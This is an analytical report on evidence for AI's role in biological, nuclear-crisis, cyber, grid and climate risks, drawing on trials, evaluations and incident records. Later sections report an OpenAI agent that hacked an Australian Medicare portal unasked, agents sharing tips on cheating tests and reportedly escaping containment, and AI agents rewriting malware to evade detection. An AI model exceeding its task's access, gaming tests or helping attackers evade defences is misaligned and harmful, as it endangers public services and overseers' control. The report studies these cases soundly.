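Only the laboratory trial revealed the errors in the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected. Researchers have now tested several of the individual steps by which AI could lead to a disaster. In biology, they measure uplift by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. For war and cyberattacks, researchers have mostly tested the AI itself, by having it run imaginary countries or attack practice networks.

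### Planning an attack on paper

In the earliest trials, people wrote plans. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recounts that OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 100 participants and found at most a mild gain in accuracy, too small to distinguish from chance. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because the models are about three years old.

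*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study, run largely by Amazon staff on a model not yet on sale. Its 527 participants had little or no training in the relevant science. Each played an imaginary attacker with a small budget and planned a chemical, biological or radiological attack, or the smuggling of nuclear material. Some used only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

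Gupta and colleagues counted the help as material only if it improved both new and revised plans by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scoring range. Only the radiological plans met this test, and the help had the least effect on the biological plans. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

In this study, a model that helped people write new plans but not revise old ones would still count as providing "no material uplift", so the finding does not rule out an effect. Nobody spent the second day revising a plan without the model, so some of the improvement in the revised plans could have come from the extra time. The scores reflect experts' opinions of what would have worked, since nobody carried out a plan.

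### Biology on a computer

AI helps novices more clearly when they can do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets relevant to biosecurity, such as working out why an experiment had failed. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those who used mid-2025 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had an accuracy of about 17%, compared with 5% for those with only the internet.

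Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which compares ratios of right to wrong answers, so it is larger than the risk ratio, which is about 3.4 (17% divided by 5%).

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that experts also attempted. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this does not show that the novices were as capable. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. About 90% of the novices with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards.

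AI made no clear difference on one problem set, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this removed the need for a literature search, which AI would otherwise have made easier.

### Biology at the bench

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether models of the same generation help people do hands-on laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

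From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. Participants had to find out for themselves which methods and materials to use.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters and also with AI more than doubling it.

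The partial results lean in AI's favour. In the AI group, 69% kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the one they planned, so it deserves less trust. If the ratio is 1.4, about three in ten of the successes with AI would not have happened without it.

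### Why high test scores did not carry over

The o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Participants in Active Site's trial could use o3, but most still failed.

Test questions are already well posed, usually in an expert's technical language, whereas a novice whose cells are dying must first notice the problem and then describe it. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Novices may also fail to recognize a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. Heavier use of AI did not predict success at growing cells.

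These findings seemed to show that the main barrier was tacit knowledge. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later analysed the participants' chats and notebooks and attributed more of the problem to the models. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them before they began the physical work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right pieces, but many had also asked for wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt.

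Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29 who chose correctly. The physical work may therefore have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared. But the 29 were not a random sample and may also have been more careful at the bench, in which case 41% is too high an estimate for novices in general.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. Hong and colleagues' results partly support this. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a mentor, but more than half of the people with only the internet succeeded. However, very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence, so success at one basic skill does not show that novices could manage all of them.

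How long the result will remain true depends on why the novices failed. A better chatbot would help only a little if they lacked hands-on skill, but it might help a lot if they failed because the chatbot gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better.

### Newer models and trained users

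Laboratory help includes choosing experiments as well as advising on known procedures. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, tested whether AI agents could choose the next experiment in 20 tasks built from real laboratory records. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria, with 95% intervals from roughly 33% to 49%. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge, but a novice would not know which hint to give. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds that tests built around charts chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results.

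People with training are better placed to use the information a model provides. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic reported in April 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written protocols with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. Even their best plans were not fully workable. This is a large gain for people who were already much closer than an undergraduate to being able to cause serious harm, but the trial again measured only written work.

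In June, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

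These are a company's judgements about its own products, and they go further than the bench trial's results. The trial tested models that were about a year older, so the two are consistent. Repeating Active Site's trial with 2026 models, including some participants with laboratory training, would test Anthropic's judgement much more directly than another written exam.

### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

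In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simulated conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. Kenneth Payne, who studies war at King's College London, summarizes the comparison as showing that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on changes in the scenario (quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, 2026).

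In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against each other in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides moved at once. Each model announced what it intended to do, then secretly chose from a list of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The chosen action could differ from the announced one. Occasionally the computer replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action to imitate an accident, and only the model whose choice was replaced knew.

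The table gives the share of each model's appearances in which it reached each level. Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic weapons are aimed at the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
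| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These rates are very high compared with the record of governments, none of which has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The models also never chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that gave ground to the opponent, even when they were losing.

The differences between the models are less certain. Each model appeared 14 times, counting a game against itself as two appearances, so Claude's 86% is 12 appearances and GPT-5.2's 64% is nine. With so few appearances, the 95% confidence interval for the use of tactical weapons runs from about 60% to 96% for Claude and from about 39% to 84% for GPT-5.2. Another 21 games could easily reverse their order.

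Deadlines seem to have mattered far more than which model was playing. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a time limit, and in all eight of its appearances in games with one. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, which differed in other ways too, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. A defence ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have thought it very cautious.

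The accident rule also affected the results. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but it twice chose a slightly less extreme action that the rule then escalated to all-out war. Without the rule, its 14% would have been zero. Only Gemini deliberately started an all-out war, in a scenario about the fear of a first strike.

Language may also matter. All of Payne's games were in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* examines whether the associations nuclear weapons have in other languages can make a model more restrained, and its full title includes the advice to ask in Japanese.

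Payne's results are good evidence that a model's advice in a crisis can be aggressive and can change abruptly with the circumstances. They are weak evidence about how often governments would go to war, because no human took part, and in a real crisis a leader could reject the advice or an officer could refuse the order. The models may also have responded as they would to a game, in which nobody dies. A more realistic experiment would give some teams of officials AI advice during a simulated crisis and others only human advisers, then compare how often each group escalated. Like the biology trials, it would measure how much AI assistance changes what people do.

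### Finding and exploiting software flaws

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's hacking skill by the length of the tasks it can handle, based on how long each task takes a human expert. AISI estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. At the pace of growth AISI estimated in early 2026, the length would reach about an hour and a half within a year.

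AISI does not treat the trend as a forecast. It limits how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the best models can do. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the newest models have also started to become too capable for the tests. Once a model solves nearly every task, the test cannot measure how much better the next one is.

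Solving separate puzzles is easier than carrying out an attack from beginning to end. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two practice networks. One imitates a company and takes 32 steps to break through, about 14 hours' work for a human expert. The other imitates an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs factories and power plants, and takes seven steps. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 9.8 of the company network's 32 steps, and 15.6 when it could work for longer. The best model from 18 months earlier had completed fewer than two. AISI found no point at which extra computing power stopped helping.

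Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, soon improved on these results, and The Decoder reports that a new Claude Mythos then became the first model to complete all of AISI's attack simulations. The improvement was not limited to one company. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the simulations from beginning to end.

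Companies can restrict who uses their strongest models, but similar abilities soon appear in models that anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI found that the best downloadable model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading restricted models at hacking. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at its current size, defenders who get early access to a restricted model have roughly half a year to fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

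These tests show what an AI can do alone against a practice network. Unlike the biology trials, they don't measure uplift, which here would mean how much more damage a criminal gang does with AI than without it. A skilled gang might gain little from a model that can do what its members already do, while an amateur might gain a great deal. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* notes that the tests also cover only some of the abilities a real attack needs.

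A practice cyberattack still resembles a real one much more closely than a written plan resembles a pandemic, because a real attacker would also work through a computer. The largest omission is the aftermath. For example, breaking into a simulated control system does not show how long a real city would be without power.

### What a null result rules out

Active Site's trial found no significant benefit from AI, but it could easily have missed a real one. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

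The trial did not rule out the benefit people had expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without, a ratio of about 2.1. The forecasters predicted 27% and 12%, a ratio of about 2.3. Both ratios lie inside the trial's interval, which extends to 2.62. The forecasters may therefore have been right about how much AI would help, although they were wrong about how many people would succeed.

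The trial makes very large effects unlikely, since a fivefold increase lies well outside the interval. Four of 77 people succeeded, so it is also unlikely that more than about 13% of such novices could have completed the core tasks in eight weeks with mid-2025 models. That is far below the half of all non-experts in the 2025 forecast's influenza scenario. Active Site had also made the work easier than it would be in reality by supplying an equipped laboratory and splitting the job into separate tasks.

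These limits apply only to the people and models in the trial, not to a trained biologist, a novice with two years to practise, or the models of December 2026. A larger trial would narrow the uncertainty. Researchers would need about 500 participants, more than three times as many as Active Site recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

### From one step to a whole pathway

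Positive results also have limits, because the biology and hacking experiments measure only capability, which is one term in the Federation of American Scientists' risk formula. Researchers cannot randomly assign participants the intent to start a pandemic.

A higher chance of success at one step raises the overall risk by the same proportion only if the other steps stay the same, and AI could change those too. If AI doubled an attacker's chance of success in the laboratory, but half of the attackers who used it gave themselves away in their chats and were arrested, the two effects would cancel out. If easy access to advice instead encouraged twice as many people to try, the risk would be four times as high.

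Results about AI also go out of date quickly. A field experiment that measures how much warming reduces wheat yields keeps most of its value, because wheat responds to heat in much the same way from year to year, but AI models change much faster. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025, Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, and Rodriguez and colleagues explained many of the failures that November. Three days later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced replacements for models that were two months old.

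## Observed effects on cyberattacks, disasters, power supply and emissions

By late 2026 there were also records of events outside the laboratory. Investigators had studied cyberattacks carried out largely by AI, engineers had seen data centres drawing thousands of megawatts disconnect from a power grid at once, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) had estimated how much electricity data centres use. Such records cover real damage but seldom include a comparison group, because attackers are not randomly assigned to use AI or work without it.

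### Cyberattacks that used AI

The espionage campaign that the Federation of American Scientists cited dates from September 2025. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into trying to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Some of the attempts succeeded.

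Within a year the method had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in which spies, criminals and lone activists used AI agents in much the same way. In most cases AI ran the attack or carried out parts of it directly, while people chose the targets and looked through the stolen data.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until they couldn't. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognize an attacker's tools, because the attacker had to build new ones by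 hand.

Criminals also carried out attacks faster. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software company and used its access to reach the company's customers. In about 34 hours it collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, attackers used one stolen token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

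These attackers mostly stole information. Criminals who attacked one energy company said they could remotely control the current in customers' home car chargers, but Anthropic reports this only as their claim.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organizations, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, describes how the attacker asked Claude to explore the utility's office network. Claude found a server that linked the offices to the control systems, identified it as important without any hint from the attacker, and studied the manufacturer's manuals. It then tried long lists of likely passwords, but none worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems.

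The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. AI therefore led an ordinary data thief towards a target the thief might otherwise have overlooked. The techniques were familiar. Dragos thinks AI mainly helped by cutting days or weeks of programming to hours, and says it does not yet see attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. None of these operations is known to have cut off anyone's water or power, so none is really comparable to the power cut in the invented heatwave.

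Investigators have measured how many records the attackers took and how long the break-ins lasted, but they have to infer how much of this would have happened without AI. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm attackers cause with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. It says that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is an informed judgement, but the company did not observe similar attackers working without AI.

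Counting the attacks that involve AI can overstate how many attacks AI caused. In an invented example, criminals made 1,000 successful attacks in the year before they took up AI and 1,500 in the year after, and they used AI in 900 of the 1,500. A newspaper could truthfully report that AI played a part in 60% of attacks that year. If nothing else changed, however, the risk ratio is 1.5 and the attributable fraction is one third, or 500 attacks. The other 400 attacks that involved AI would have succeeded without it.

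Cybercrime at least has a baseline, such as the one Murray and colleagues assembled for ransomware. Estimating a multiplier would also require figures for how many attackers now use AI, and a way to account for changes in defences, the number of criminals and the value of what they steal.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website, although nobody had asked it to attack anything. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to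 run commands on the server without a password.

The agent read parts of internal files, listed others and created a small test file. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the government confirmed the agent had accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept its access.

This was a direct AI hazard, though a small one. It shows that an agent given a harmless task can attack a real public service, but not how often this happens or that an agent could do far worse.

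OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, using an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later, and another week passed before the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator knew. If the agent had left behind something that spread, officials would have lost nearly three months in which to stop it.

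### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it judged the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. To give defenders a head start, it gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in credits, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on whether the model deserved this treatment. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and building an exploit (a working way to use the flaw). Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, which mostly measure exploit building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months). The AI Security Institute's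 *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* likewise found a significant improvement on multi-step attacks in controlled tests.

Epoch AI counted the serious flaws in real software that 21 notable organizations had publicly recorded. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

These figures count flaws that defenders found, so they aren't risk ratios, although they resemble them and have a baseline. Repairing a flaw makes software safer, but publishing it could temporarily increase the risk because attackers learn where to look. Anthropic describes criminals racing to exploit such flaws before everyone has installed the repair. Whether a surge in recorded flaws raises or lowers the number of successful attacks depends on how quickly hospitals, power companies and others update their machines.

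It is also unclear how much of the surge came from the model. Glasswing paid for a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. There is some evidence for this from curl, widely used and heavily checked software for transferring data. Its developers had reportedly already searched it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead developer saw no sign that it was better than those tools. By contrast, the security company Palo Alto Networks said the newest models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year of its security testing in under three weeks.

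A fair test would give an older model and a newer one the same software and the same budget, then count the real flaws each found. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain is mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, both of which save people time. But early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still had to direct the models and check their findings, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

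Anthropic reported in September that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Mythos and Fable. The attackers in its report used less capable models. This is consistent with the restrictions having worked, but also means criminals could do serious damage without the most capable models, so guarding only those models leaves much of the risk in place.

### False pictures and better forecasts in disasters

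In December 2025, a hoax picture that was probably made with AI stopped trains in north-west England. The picture, posted on social media after a small earthquake, appeared to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, halted trains across the bridge at night while staff inspected it. They found nothing wrong and the line reopened after about an hour and a half, but 32 trains were delayed.

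The change in behaviour and its cost are both on record in this case. AI's part is less certain, since a skilled forger could have made a similar picture with ordinary editing software. AI mainly makes such pictures quick and easy to produce. Network Rail's decision was sensible, because crossing a broken bridge would be far worse than waiting for an inspection. The danger would be greater if false pictures became so common that staff began to ignore real ones.

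It is usually much harder to show that a false picture changed what people did. After Hurricane Helene struck the United States in 2024, many people shared an AI-made picture of a crying girl in a boat with a puppy. The picture may have misled or upset people, but that is not evidence that anyone went to the wrong place or refused help. Rumours that needed no AI did affect the response to the same storm. Amid false stories about the federal relief agency, its workers in part of North Carolina briefly stopped going door to door after reports of threats. A researcher would have to measure AI's effect against the baseline of such rumours.

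Weather forecasting provides a much better comparison because researchers can give an AI model and a conventional physical model the same past weather data, then check both forecasts against what happened next. In Google DeepMind's 2023 test, its GraphCast model was more accurate than the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of 1,380 measures, which covered different weather variables, altitudes and numbers of days ahead. The centre began running its own AI model alongside the physical one in February 2025.

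A more accurate forecast can reduce a storm's death toll without changing the storm, so the risk ratio for better forecasts should be below 1. Researchers have measured the gain in accuracy but only inferred the number of lives saved, because a warning helps only if it reaches people who have somewhere to go and decide to leave. To estimate the effect on deaths, they would need to compare similar storms or districts with and without the better warnings.

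Climate change could limit the gain from AI weather forecasting. The models learn from past weather, and warming produces heat and rain outside the range of that data. Average accuracy over thousands of ordinary days is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will forecast record-breaking weather, when warnings matter most.

### Data centres that leave the grid together

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a power line failed in northern Virginia. About 3,800 megawatts of demand soon moved from the grid to back-up power, Wharton (2026) told a committee of PJM, the regional grid operator, in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. PJM had never seen a larger event of this kind.

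A grid has to match supply and demand continuously. If a lot of demand disappears, power stations suddenly produce too much, and voltage and frequency rise. If they rise too far, equipment shuts down to prevent damage, which can lead to a blackout. In July the safety system correctly disconnected the faulty line, but data centres then disconnected too, causing spikes in both voltage and frequency, according to PJM. The first drop in demand alone was 2,970 megawatts.

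The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in Virginia in July 2024. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, explains in *Incident Review Large Load Loss* that a fault on another line led to the sudden loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand, which grid operators had not expected. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* reports another loss of 1,800 megawatts in February 2025, and compares losses of this size to a large nuclear power station starting up without warning.

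In the 2024 event, small faults led to a larger disturbance. The line had six short circuits, none longer than 66 milliseconds, POWER Magazine reports. Safety equipment cleared all of them properly, but the voltage dipped each time, and the data centres' own equipment responded by disconnecting them from the grid. Most of the lost demand dropped off on the third dip and did not return for hours. The grid's frequency took four minutes to settle, and operators had to switch off equipment that was holding the voltage up.

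Each data centre was protecting its own computers, and any one of them could have disconnected from the grid with little effect. The problem arose because many large customers reacted to the same voltage dip in the same way. Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate this kind of shared dependence with ladders tied together.

AI is only part of the cause, because the loads were data centres, which also store files, run websites and process payments. Cryptocurrency mines have disconnected in a similar way, with 25 losses of 100 to 400 megawatts each on two US grids between late 2023 and early 2025. AI adds to the problem mainly by leading companies to build more and larger data centres. It may also create a separate problem, as the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes AI data centres whose demand repeatedly swings by more than half their capacity within a second.

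The megawatts and frequency changes in these events are measured, but three events are too few to calculate a trend in risk, even though the largest was two and a half times the size of the first. Engineers could still estimate a multiplier, because they understand power grids well enough to simulate them. Using much the same method as climate attribution, they could run two sets of simulations of the same fault, one with data centres that stay connected during a voltage dip and one with data centres that disconnect, and count the blackouts in each set.

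Data centre owners can reduce the danger by changing their equipment's settings so that it tolerates short voltage dips, and grid operators can require them to. In November 2026, NERC and PJM sent the federal energy regulator separate proposals for such large computing loads (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage worldwide by 2030, which could support the grid if owners had an incentive to offer it. Grid companies also use AI to spot equipment that is about to fail.

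### Electricity use and emissions

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Data centres accounted for roughly a twelfth of that year's growth in the world's electricity use.

AI's share is less clear. The IEA reports that centres focused on AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and an upper limit on their total can be calculated from the growth rates. All data centres together used about 70 TWh more than in 2024. If AI centres had caused the whole increase, a 50% rise would have taken them from about 140 to 210 TWh. AI centres therefore consumed at most about 44% of the 485 TWh, unless other data centres used less than before. AI's own electricity use would still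 differ from this figure, because ordinary data centres run some AI and AI centres may do other work.

| What the figure describes | IEA figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by all data centres, 2025 | 485 TWh | Estimate of actual use |
| The same, 2030 | 950 TWh | Projection |
| Data centres' yearly emissions, 2035 | About 350 million tonnes | Projection |
| Energy that AI could save by 2035 | Over 13 exajoules, or about 3,600 TWh | Modelled potential |
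| Extra energy demand if AI speeds up economic growth, 2035 | 1% to 4% | Economic model |

The projected 350 million tonnes from data centres would be twice the present amount but only about 2% of emissions from electricity generation, equivalent to a risk ratio of about 1.02. AI's other effects on global risks are harder to express this way, though this ratio applies only to emissions, not to the disasters that follow from them.

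The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 °C. Ten years of emissions at 350 million tonnes a year would thus add less than 0.002 °C. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports from the agency's latest World Energy Outlook that the world is on course for at least 2.4 °C of warming this century. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen were right that training AI emits carbon, but on these projections AI's emissions contribute little to climate change.

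The IEA thinks data centre growth could speed up after 2030, once companies have overcome current shortages of chips, grid connections and electrical equipment. Some American developers plan to burn gas on site rather than wait for a grid connection. To supply a data centre reliably, they have to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it needs. The IEA thinks on-site gas could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States.

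Data centres can have large local effects even when their share of global electricity demand is small. A town beside a cluster of them may need new power lines and power stations long before global demand changes noticeably.

### Savings that no meter can record

An electricity meter can record what a data centre uses, but the electricity a factory saves by using AI has to be estimated, because nobody can measure what the factory would have used without it.

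The IEA estimates that AI could reduce energy costs in energy-intensive industries by three to ten percentage points by adjusting how plants run. It estimates that if this and other already well-documented uses of AI spread widely, they could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the energy that the world's consumers and businesses would use. This is nearly four times the electricity that data centres may need in 2030.

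Subtracting one figure from the other does not show that AI saves energy overall, because the data centres already exist or are under construction, whereas the savings depend on companies overcoming barriers to adoption. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. Much equipment is also not connected to anything that AI could control. The effect of an energy saving on emissions depends on the energy source. A steelworks that burns less coal avoids far more carbon than an office that uses less solar power.

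If AI makes economies grow faster, people will buy and produce more, which the IEA estimates could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. This could cancel out a 3% saving, although the two percentages are only roughly comparable because they come from different calculations with slightly different bases. The IEA expects energy policy and technology to matter much more than AI-driven growth.

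Savings can also shrink through the rebound effect, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper or more efficient. For example, a driver with a more fuel-efficient car may drive further. The energy that AI needs for a given task has recently fallen by at least 90% each year, yet AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If the energy needed had fallen by 90% for every task, they would have done about 15 times as much work as in 2024.

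Only part of that growth is rebound. People would have used AI more anyway as it improved, and newer uses, such as making a video or running an agent, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple written answer. Measuring the rebound would require an estimate of how much people would have used AI if it had become more capable but no more efficient. Without that estimate, the record shows only that total energy use rose despite greater efficiency.

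### How heat, drought and war affect data centres

Climate change also threatens the data centres that AI runs in. On 19 July 2022, when Britain recorded a temperature above 40 °C for the first time, cooling failed in London data centres used by Google and Oracle. Both data centres of Guy's and St Thomas', a large London hospital group, also broke down that day, and doctors and nurses had to work without their usual electronic records.

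The failures were unrelated to AI, but a hospital that relied on AI for more of its work would have lost more. AI equipment is also harder to cool. The IEA compares the heat from one rack of AI servers, a cabinet the size of a large refrigerator, to that of 30 gas boilers.

Data center operators can cool their buildings by evaporating water, which saves electricity but adds to demand for water during droughts. If they use electric cooling, they need the most power on hot afternoons, when other people are also running air conditioning. Competition for that power is likely to grow. Evans reports that global demand for cooling is set to overtake demand for heating in 2026, and that cooling will account for 40% of the growth in useful energy over the next decade.

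Engineers can calculate how much extra cooling a data centre needs on a hot day, and climate scientists can estimate how much more likely warming has made such days. Combining these figures would give a multiplier for the risk of overheating. The effect of overheating on patients or the power supply depends on back-up systems, which differ between buildings.

The IEA notes that combatants have also targeted data centres in conflict zones. A government that moved its hospitals, payments and army onto AI would give its enemies another reason to attack the data centres it relied on.

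### Why incident records are hard to read

Anthropic can see attacks that use its own models, but not those that use a competitor's model or one running on the attacker's computer. It publishes only some of what it sees, and describes the cases in its September report as notable and new, not typical. An earlier Anthropic study covered 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This larger sample still omits attackers the company didn't notice. A rise in bans could mean that attackers had become more active or that Anthropic had become better at catching them.

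Companies also decide when to tell the public about their own systems' failures. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI agents took over a wiki site and used it to exchange tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. Without a standard, a company that looks hard for problems and publishes them can appear more dangerous than one that does neither.

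Public databases depend on these disclosures and on the news stories that follow. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, has an AI-written summary that describes breaches at two companies, Hugging Face and Modal. But according to the explanation below the summary, no direct harm has occurred, and security breaches are among the harms that might follow. Anyone who counted incidents by their labels would carry this inconsistency into the count.

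Benefits are even less likely to appear in incident databases. If a bank uses AI to fix a security flaw before criminals find it, there is no attack to record. Similarly, a family that leaves before a flood because of an AI-based warning is not counted among the casualties. A complete incident database would therefore still not show whether AI has reduced a risk on balance.

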